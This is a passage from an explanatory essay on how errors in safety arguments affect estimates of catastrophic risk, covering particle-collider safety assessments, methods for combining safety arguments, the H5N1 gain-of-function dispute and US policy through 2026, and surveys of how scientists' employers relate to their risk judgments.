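Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong because his theory left out the heat supplied by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. Castle Bravo's designers had an adequate theory but a bad model. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Checking the arithmetic would have saved the spacecraft, but it would not have corrected Kelvin's estimate.

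Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. The argument's upper bound on the risk of disaster was two in a billion per year.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Nobody has measured the error rate of arguments about catastrophic risk, so Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used error rates from other fields. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For calculation errors, they used data from hospitals, where staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic and have more time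 to check it, but the three researchers doubted they were better by many orders of magnitude. They settled on an estimate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

These rates transfer poorly to physics. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that journals had retracted only 0.035% of physics papers published from 2000 to 2024, about a tenth of the rate in electrical engineering and computer science. Fraud accounts for much of the recent surge in retractions, so today's rates are an even weaker guide to honest mistakes than older ones. Rates can also be low because nobody looked for errors. In hospitals, a wrong dose may go straight into a patient, whereas a mistake in a published safety argument has to get past co-authors, referees and hostile readers. The mistake also has to be big enough to matter, and an error of a factor of ten would have made no difference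 to the Los Alamos argument about the energy needed to ignite the air.

Johnson nevertheless applied borrowed error rates to the LHC and suggested a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that its safety assessment was wrong. The one-in-10 figure seems to be a misreading. Johnson took it to mean that one in 10 articles in two leading journals had flawed statistics, but *Probing the Improbable* says that one in 10 individual statistical results was flawed, mostly because of rounding or copying errors.

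Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, translated part of a widely cited 2006 physics paper into Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof, and found that the paper's main theorem was false. The mistake concerns only borderline cases, and Tooby-Smith expects it to have little effect on later work. But he had chosen the paper because he expected it to be easy and probably correct, and it was one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to check this way. Finding an error so early suggests that an error rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic for theoretical physics, although a single case can't establish a rate.

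AI tools can check far more papers, but the error rates they produce depend heavily on the tool. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reported errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of mathematics papers, depending on the field, but gave two different rates for one of the fields. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 machine-learning papers, and human experts confirmed 83% of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined. Three open-weight models tested in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) flagged "clear errors" in most of the articles they read, but a spot check showed that some of these were trivial or not errors.

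The history of collider safety is more relevant than any of these rates, though it is very short. Physicists had to withdraw, revise or replace three of the assurances they gave between 1999 and 2003, each within about five years. On that record, serious flaws in first safety arguments are common. But each time, physicists fixed the argument and still concluded that the collider was safe, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that the experiment is dangerous.

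### Adding a second argument

A second safety argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when the arguments fail, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from one in a million to one in a billion.

Safety arguments that share an assumption can fail together. Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s. According to Strigini (2025), Bev Littlewood began asking in that decade how anyone could justify Airbus's claim of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed two arguments for relying on an idealised safety system. In one, testers run the system thousands of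 times and see no failures. In the other, engineers prove that the program matches its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the system is safe, and the testers may also be looking for the wrong things.

In one of their examples, an assessor with only the proof would see a 12% chance that the system was not safe enough, and one with only the tests would see a 7.4% chance. Multiplying these figures, as if the arguments were independent, gives 0.9%. Allowing for the shared weakness gives 6.2%, only slightly lower than the figure for the tests alone.

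A long run of tests without a failure can even reduce confidence in a system. The system may be excellent, or the testers may be unable to recognise a failure. With one rather extreme set of starting beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure cut an assessor's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' confidence ever falls in this way.

A similar allowance applies when counting the layers of Giddings and Mangano's black-hole argument, because the layers on evaporation and electric charge could fail together. The evidence from white dwarfs does not depend on either. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2026) that safety arguments are usually drawn as a tree of claims and evidence, which hides any single factor that could undermine several branches.

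Engineers disagree about how to quantify confidence in a safety argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the method used in the paper, 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed that method, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives low confidence to almost any large argument, whatever its structure. Their new method distinguishes parts that must all hold from parts that back one another up. The 30-step calculation for RHIC is open to the same criticism if some of its steps support each other.

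The new method also has a weakness, because adding evidence can lower the confidence it assigns to a claim. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two are independent and sufficient, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the tests would be just as good if the two were not independent.

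### Objections

A flaw in a safety argument could mean that the risk is higher or lower than reported. *Probing the Improbable* argues that when the reported probability is close to zero, the true one can be much higher but only slightly lower. This is right for a best estimate but less convincing for a bound built from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, because many of the errors in such an argument will overstate the risk. For example, when physicists later measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they found that the Los Alamos assumption was too pessimistic.

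A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg admit this, but calculate how low it would have to be for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths to run the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument for it, and wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to do more work before the LHC started.

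But a physicist could reasonably have thought 0.15% far too high. A disaster would have required extra dimensions of the right size, black holes that never evaporate, and several other unlikely things, and a slip in a calculation about white dwarfs would not have made any of them more likely. Similarly, people trust a figure of one in 100 million for a single lottery ticket, even though someone may have miscalculated it, because most mistakes would not mean that ticket was more likely to win than any other. The formula cannot settle such a disagreement, but it shows which number is in dispute.

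Some people worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The three researchers answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made a similar joke in defense of the LHC, saying there was a minuscule chance that it "might make dragons that might eat us up". Johnson replies that the collider's critics had in mind a specific mechanism, which physicists themselves had proposed, and weren't relying on the fact that quantum mechanics allows almost anything. This distinction is right, but people still have to judge how plausible a mechanism must be before they take it seriously.

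Ord and his co-authors also apply their argument to itself, since they may have made a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the reported risk of one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million, the average risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk.

### How improbable is improbable enough?

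Price's "big bang, low bar" principle is that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it. In its defense he cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that people already treat errors differently depending on how much harm they do. Emergency departments check many healthy people for heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

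Price, writing about AI, suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude ceiling on acceptable risk to the whole species. With eight billion people alive, that ceiling would allow 800 expected deaths. Kent's limit for an experiment that might destroy the Earth, well below 10<sup>−15</sup> a year, is at least 100 million times stricter. But an argument with a one-in-1,000 chance of failure can't bring the estimated risk down to 10<sup>−15</sup> unless the estimate was already below about 10<sup>−12</sup> without it. Applied strictly, Kent's limit and the formula would together stop almost any experiment for which somebody could describe a plausible catastrophe.

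Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomically large reward in return for a wallet. If tiny probabilities always count in proportion to the stakes, anyone can win an argument by raising the stakes. Price thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. But it is relevant to colliders, because nobody can tell by judgment alone whether a strange scenario has a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> or 10<sup>−18</sup>, and with billions of lives at stake, the choice between those figures may decide the answer.

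The principle can also favour taking a risk. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) extend it to the harm of missing something good. They argue that scientists dismissed cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a tabletop device, too quickly given what cheap, clean energy would be worth. Some of them work in the field, so they have a stake in that conclusion. But if an improbable benefit can justify keeping a line of research open, supporters of a risky experiment can use the same reasoning. The principle is therefore a better guide to how hard to look for a danger than to whether to go ahead. Even a very unlikely way of destroying the planet is worth a year's work by two theorists to check, whereas abandoning a collider means giving up far more.

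### Ways to find the flaw

*Probing the Improbable* recommends having other people repeat the calculations independently, and looking for different theories and models that lead to the same answer. Repeating a calculation catches slips, and proof checkers such as Lean can now catch them more reliably than people do. Neither would have caught Kelvin's mistake, because both check only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and his assumptions were wrong. A second argument based on different physics is more useful for finding that kind of error than having someone else check the first argument.

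Another remedy, which Calogero proposed during the dispute over RHIC, is to set up two opposing teams. A blue team assesses the risk, and a red team argues that the experiment is dangerous. They criticise each other's work in repeated rounds and revise their models and estimates. This guards against the tendency to stop checking once you get the answer you wanted. Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, where people from outside the company would have the explicit job of finding flaws in its reasoning.

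Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg believed that measures like these could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they cited no measurements. It is somewhat encouraging that Kent, in effect a one-man red team in the collider disputes, found a real gap in the supernova argument. But he also doubled one of the risks by mistake, and Plaga's attack on the LHC contained a far larger error, so a red team's work needs checking too. A red team that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that its members were capable of finding a flaw. For colliders, a capable team would probably require particle physicists who are paid to argue against their own field.

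The remaining remedy is to test the argument on smaller, more common accidents. If a method for estimating catastrophes also predicts how often minor mishaps happen, people can check those predictions against the record. This suits work that often goes wrong in small ways, such as research on dangerous viruses. It doesn't help with the risk of a black hole destroying the Earth, because that accident has no minor version.

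## Accident records: the dispute over gain-of-function virus research

People who work with dangerous germs regularly prick themselves or spill samples, and occasionally fall ill, so researchers can use records of these small accidents to estimate the risk of a laboratory pandemic. But in 2014 and 2015, a critic and a defender of the same flu experiments started from the same accident figures and reached estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

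### Airborne bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. Both groups wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread among people, and which genetic changes health officials should watch for. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the changes in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain.

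*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". When he and Kawaoka submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the editors asked for a review from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government and has 25 voting members from fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement. The board recommended that the journals leave out details that would let someone repeat the work to do harm. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and more data, it voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

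The board had mostly considered deliberate misuse. Many critics were more worried about an accident, and in January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they kept extending the pause and ended it after a year, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. They were following the precedent of the moratorium before Asilomar, but Berg and his colleagues had called for that one before anyone did the most worrying experiments, while the flu researchers had already finished theirs.

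### The accidents of 2014

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which many people regarded as a model of safe practice, had a series of accidents. Its staff took anthrax bacteria out of a high-containment laboratory, mistakenly believing they were dead. They also sent out a flu sample without knowing it contained H5N1. At another federal laboratory, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox.

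In July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group warned that newly created viruses might cause a pandemic. ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen* quotes the group's figure that incidents with regulated germs had been happening more than twice a week in the United States, which is over 700 in seven years. But the CDC received reports of only 11 infections among workers from 2004 to 2010, so the great majority of incidents seem to have harmed nobody.

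In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH-funded projects on these viruses, and it was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits.

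### Two calculations

In December 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who ran a health security centre in Baltimore, showed how an assessment might work. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, they multiplied the chance of an infection by the chance that it would spread and by the number of people it would kill.

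1. *Infection.* From 2004 to 2010, workers in American biosafety level 3 laboratories caught four infections from the germs and toxins that the government regulates most tightly. (Level 3 corresponds to the P3 laboratories that alarmed Cambridge in 1976.) The record covered about 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a chance of 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. *Spread.* A computer simulation of a flu escape had put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 10% to 20%. Simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
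3. *Deaths.* Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, the toll would be between about 17 million and 1.6 billion. The article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip, because only 17 million fits the final result.

Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this research. They called the calculation illustrative and said it might be too high because, among other reasons, most of these laboratories were safer than ordinary biosafety level 3 laboratories, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. It might also be too low, since other countries could take up the research with weaker safeguards.

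A month later Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that an average over many laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own. His staff handled the virus only through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, kept at low pressure so that any leak would draw air inwards. They worked in pairs when handling animals, were vaccinated against the strain they were studying, and would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any exposure. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each of these precautions in turn.

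| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | No figure, but far fewer |

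Fouchier used the higher end of his range and concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

### A factor of 40 million

Fouchier's figures are per person, but his laboratory had ten people, so they can be converted into figures for the whole laboratory. On that basis, he puts the chance of infection about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby do, and the chance of spread 20,000 times lower. Eight adjustments account for the whole difference.

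| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses: none, which he treats as fewer than one, instead of four | 4 times | CDC record |
| Counts per worker, for a laboratory of ten | 3.4 times | CDC record |
| Sealed cabinets, protective clothing, training, work in pairs | 10 times | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 3 times | Studies of ordinary flu vaccine |
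| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | Studies of flu patients' contacts and of bird flu |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 times | Assumption |
| Quarantine | 100 times | One contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | Assumption |

The three roundest numbers, 10, 100 and 100, together lower the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, the laboratory would be expected to start a pandemic once in roughly 300,000 to 4 million years. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, that rate gives as few as about 4 or as many as about 5,000 expected deaths a year.

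Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), disputed almost every row. They began with Fouchier's inference that no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years meant a rate below one in 2,044. By the rule that Eypasch and colleagues gave to surgeons, the 95% upper bound is three in 2,044, or 0.15%, close to the 0.2% he was trying to replace. Even this bound is too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories that worked at other safety levels or handled only bacteria. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used the same inflated total to show that the risk was *at least* 0.2%, whereas Fouchier used it to set an upper limit, although he acknowledged in the same letter that the total was too large for that.

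He also counted some precautions twice. Many of the workers in the CDC record had been vaccinated and promptly treated, so the 0.2% already partly reflects those protections. The simulation of a flu escape likewise assumed that health officials would try to isolate any case they noticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccines and drugs, if they worked at all against an altered strain, might together reduce the virus an infected worker passed on by a factor of 5 to 8, but not by 100.

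Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but several would fail together if nobody noticed the exposure. An infected worker who feels well gets no antiviral drugs and does not go into quarantine. For both factors of 100 to hold, perhaps no more than one in several thousand infections could go unnoticed. But a review of past laboratory infections had found that, in most cases, nobody could identify the cause. The CDC accidents were a further warning, because staff had carried germs out of the high-containment laboratory believing them harmless, and the safety cabinets there could not protect people in other buildings.

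Lipsitch and Inglesby cited Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about flawed arguments, and Fouchier's figure illustrates it well. If there were only a 1% chance that his reasoning was wrong, and the true risk in that case were Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, the overall risk would be about one in a million per year. That is more than 30,000 times his highest figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers are still unreliable. With only four infections, chance alone could have made the rate several times too high or too low. At their second source, an NIH institute, level 3 workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The CDC record gives a rate per person about 170 times lower. Much of the difference probably arises because the CDC counted everyone with permission to enter, however rarely they did, whereas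 the institute counted hours worked. The CDC record is evidence of the risk, but nobody had recorded how much work the infections came from.

Fouchier was right that a risk estimate must account for good precautions, and his critics agreed, but they wanted impartial assessors to decide how much those precautions reduced the risk. Even if his laboratory were 100 times safer than average, their lowest estimate would still be about 20 expected deaths a year.

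### A clean record, with one doubtful entry

Fouchier also argued that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection in ten years of flu transmission studies. But even if ten laboratories had done such studies for the whole decade, that would be only 100 laboratory-years. A clean record of that length shows only that a laboratory's yearly chance of an infection is probably below 3%, a limit 15 times the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby had assumed.

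Fouchier also wrote that there was no recorded release of a flu virus in more than a century of research. The possible exception is the 1977 epidemic, when a human flu strain that had vanished in the 1950s returned almost unchanged. Some scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened, and that researchers at the time used little containment and tested live strains on people. His answer is a fair reason not to count 1977 against modern high-containment laboratories, but it does little to support the claim that flu research has never caused an epidemic.

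### What the experiments were for

Natural flu pandemics have begun about every 30 years over the past century, and Fouchier pointed out that the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Kent had already answered a similar argument about colliders and asteroids by saying that a large natural risk does not excuse adding an artificial one. But flu research might also reduce the natural risk of pandemics, whereas colliders do nothing to reduce the risk from asteroids. One pandemic in 30 years is a chance of about 3% a year. If the ferret experiments lowered that chance from 3% to even 2.97%, they would save about as many lives as one laboratory would endanger on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, assuming that the pandemics were equally deadly. The balance of risks therefore depends heavily on whether the experiments reduced the natural one.

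Supporters could point to some definite uses. The experiments proved that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals, which some flu experts had doubted, and no safer study could have proved it as directly. Flu scientists at the CDC also said that they had sent a team to Cambodia because H5N1 viruses there carried changes seen in the ferret studies. They had used the same kind of evidence to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu.

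Lipsitch and Inglesby did not dispute that officials used the results, but argued that nobody knew whether the results improved decisions, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, so officials looking for that sign would have paid less attention to it. Some governments had also been stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as developing better vaccines or doing safer studies of how flu spreads. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) had already made considering alternatives an ethical condition, citing the Nuremberg Code. The Code, a standard for medical research drawn up after the Second World War,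 allows experiments that endanger human life only if there is no safer way to get the same benefit.

The risk and the benefit also both depend on how well ferrets predict what happens in people. If a virus that spreads between ferrets usually fails to spread between people, the experiments are safer than critics feared, but they are also a worse guide to which wild viruses are dangerous. Fouchier argued that the experiments were safer for this reason but still defended their usefulness. He replied that animal experiments can teach general principles even when their results do not transfer directly, which is true but doesn't help an official decide which virus in Cambodia to worry about. The critics had the opposite difficulty, since they treated ferrets as a good guide to the danger and a poor guide to the benefit. They answered that even if only a quarter of the ferret viruses were dangerous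 to people, the risk would fall by just three quarters, while officials would be chasing the wrong virus most of the time.

*Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 estimates of how readily flu spreads in ferrets and people. The ferret results explained 66% of the variation in how readily different types of flu spread in people. Ferrets are therefore a fairly good guide to the broad differences between types, which supports taking both the danger and the usefulness of the experiments seriously. The result is weaker evidence about any single altered strain.

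### Insiders on both sides

Fouchier was an insider. He declared in his letter that the European Union and the NIH had funded his work on these experiments, and that he held a patent related to flu viruses. His descriptions of the virus changed with the circumstances. In 2011 he called it one of the most dangerous viruses that anyone could make. By early 2012, when the board was considering whether he could publish, he stressed that it spread less well than seasonal flu and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, complained that this was "not what was in the paper". Fouchier did have data, but only six ferrets had caught the virus through the air, so the true death rate could have been as high as 46%. The board had plenty of expertise, but it depended on Fouchier for the facts about his virus.

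Lipsitch and Inglesby did not make viruses more transmissible and had no experiments to lose, so they were closer to being adjacent experts. They still had interests in the outcome, though milder ones than Fouchier's. Lipsitch studied infectious diseases with NIH money, and Inglesby's centre existed to study threats of this sort. The work they wanted funded instead included the kinds of public health research that people in their fields do.

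Each side was most useful in its own area of expertise. Fouchier knew what happened inside the biosafety cabinets, which nobody could have learned from the CDC's totals. The epidemiologists knew how to interpret a record with no events, and how an outbreak starts when nobody has noticed the first case.

The NIH was also an insider. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces both ferret studies to a single NIH award. The agency ran the biosecurity board's office as well, and now had to commission the independent assessment that both sides said they wanted.

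### The Gryphon assessment

The NIH gave the job to Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm with no virus laboratory. Its final report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, came out in April 2016 and was more than 1,000 pages long. The NIH separately commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, to help the board decide how to weigh the results.

Gryphon could model what would happen after an escape. Its analysts simulated how much an outbreak would worsen if an experiment changed one of the virus's traits, such as how easily it spreads or how often it kills. They found that most changes made little difference, but a few could make an escape much more dangerous. This distinction was useful because the funding pause had covered many different experiments under one name.

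The firm concluded that too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate with any confidence how often an escape would happen, so it gave most of its results as comparisons. It assessed theft and misuse partly in numbers and the benefits almost entirely in words, relying heavily on interviews with researchers, many of whom had a stake in the answer.

Critics complained that this left out the actual risk, which Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for. A ratio doesn't show it. If an altered virus is ten times as likely as the original to cause a pandemic, that could mean ten times one in 10,000 or ten times one in 33 billion. Gryphon's refusal to guess was still better than choosing a factor of 10 because it was round. Gryphon had time, money and no experiment of its own to defend, and it had looked for the missing data and confirmed that nobody had collected them.

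### From a pause to a ban

In May 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a review by a panel of federal officials. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, the 2017 framework applied to viruses and other germs that had been enhanced and were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It gave no figure for acceptable risk.

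By early 2019 the panel had approved new bird flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, without publishing its reasons. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish such reviews before the experiments began and to have a senior official sign each approval. Their paper came out on January 22, 2020, as a new coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, China.

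Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, but the possibility of a laboratory origin changed the politics of gain-of-function research. Until then the argument had mostly been among specialists, and *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* describes how the pandemic revived their unsettled controversy. Many people no longer trusted virologists to judge the safety of virology, or the NIH to supervise research it paid for.

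In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined the 2017 framework with older rules on research that could be misused. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the suspensions that followed covered 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so they were very different from research on airborne bird flu.

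The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban now covers work on any biological agent that could seriously harm society, not only germs that might cause a pandemic, if the work is meant to produce one of seven results or has a substantial risk of doing so. These results include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist treatment, and recreating one that has died out. Creating mirror organisms also counts. The policy does not apply to privately funded work at institutions that take no federal research money. It also exempts research done purely on computers, unless the research involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

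Research that only might produce such a result goes to a single new review body. Its members need expertise in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, and must not have conflicts of interest. The body is independent of the researchers but not of the government, which calls it a third party even though federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it. Even so, the agency paying for an experiment no longer judges it.

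The first task, noticing the danger, still falls to the scientists doing the research. Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project could count as dangerous. The review body sees the projects that scientists or funding agencies flag, and may check up to a quarter of the rest each year. A scientist who fails to recognise and report a dangerous result could lose federal funding for up to five years. This penalty gives researchers a strong reason to report dangers, but also a reason to avoid any work that a reviewer might later question.

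The rules also leave much to judgment. Research has the "potential" to be dangerous if experts would expect the bad result with "a non-trivial likelihood", which could mean one in ten or one in 10,000. The policy bans dangerous research in any circumstance, yet a footnote tells readers to weigh its possible contribution to medicines and vaccines. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for over a decade, said the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a similar objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training than ban the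 work.

The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Projects suspended in 2025 stay on hold until the NIH has its own requirements in place, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

### Counting accidents properly

A less dramatic proposal, the draft biosafety policy that the NIH published in August 2026, might do more to settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics. It would replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the new policy would cover all biological hazards, not just altered genes. Laboratories would have to report every confirmed or possible infection of a worker, any escape that might endanger the public, and every incident at the two strictest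 safety levels, according to an NIH summary of the changes (2026). CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* adds that the agency wants a centre to analyse the reports.

Estimating risk requires knowing how much work was done as well as how many accidents happened. In 2015 Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish its figures separately for each safety level, so that anyone could calculate the rate of infection at each one. A centre that collected accident reports and the hours people spent in each kind of laboratory could test Fouchier's claim that sealed cabinets make infections ten times rarer. It would still take years to learn much about a single laboratory, because at the rate in the CDC record a typical one would go about 500 years between infections.

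## Surveys and forecasts that compare insiders with outsiders

Fouchier and his two critics had different jobs, but three people are too few to show whether working in a field changes how scientists judge its dangers. Surveys of hundreds of scientists provide better evidence, especially when they include people with the same training but different employers.

### Toxicologists and nuclear waste

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, asked 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, the same questions about chemicals. The toxicologists were better informed about dose and paid much more attention to it. Many of the residents thought of a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and fewer than half recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer.

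Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests predict effects on people, but they became less confident than the others when the question described an animal test that had found a chemical to cause cancer. Industry and university toxicologists both knew the respectable reasons to doubt that tumours in heavily dosed rats mean cancer in people, so knowledge alone does not easily explain why the industry group trusted the tests more in general but less when the result was bad for business.

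The shortened version of *Intuitive Toxicology* calls this affiliation bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". Toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether their main method worked at all, which left room for other influences. A later Canadian survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, again found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and general view of society. Scientists judging unprecedented catastrophes are nearly always working at the limits of their expertise, where *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values influence them most.

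Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Whatever their field, those in universities and in state or local government saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than business consultants and those in federal organisations or private laboratories. Life scientists also saw more danger than physicists, chemists and engineers, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

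The difference between fields is harder to interpret than the difference between employers. Physicists and engineers are closer to the nuclear industry but also know more about reactors and storage, while life scientists know more about what radiation does to living things. Neither survey can show that an employer changed anybody's mind, because someone who already thinks chemicals are mostly harmless will be more willing to work for a company that makes them.

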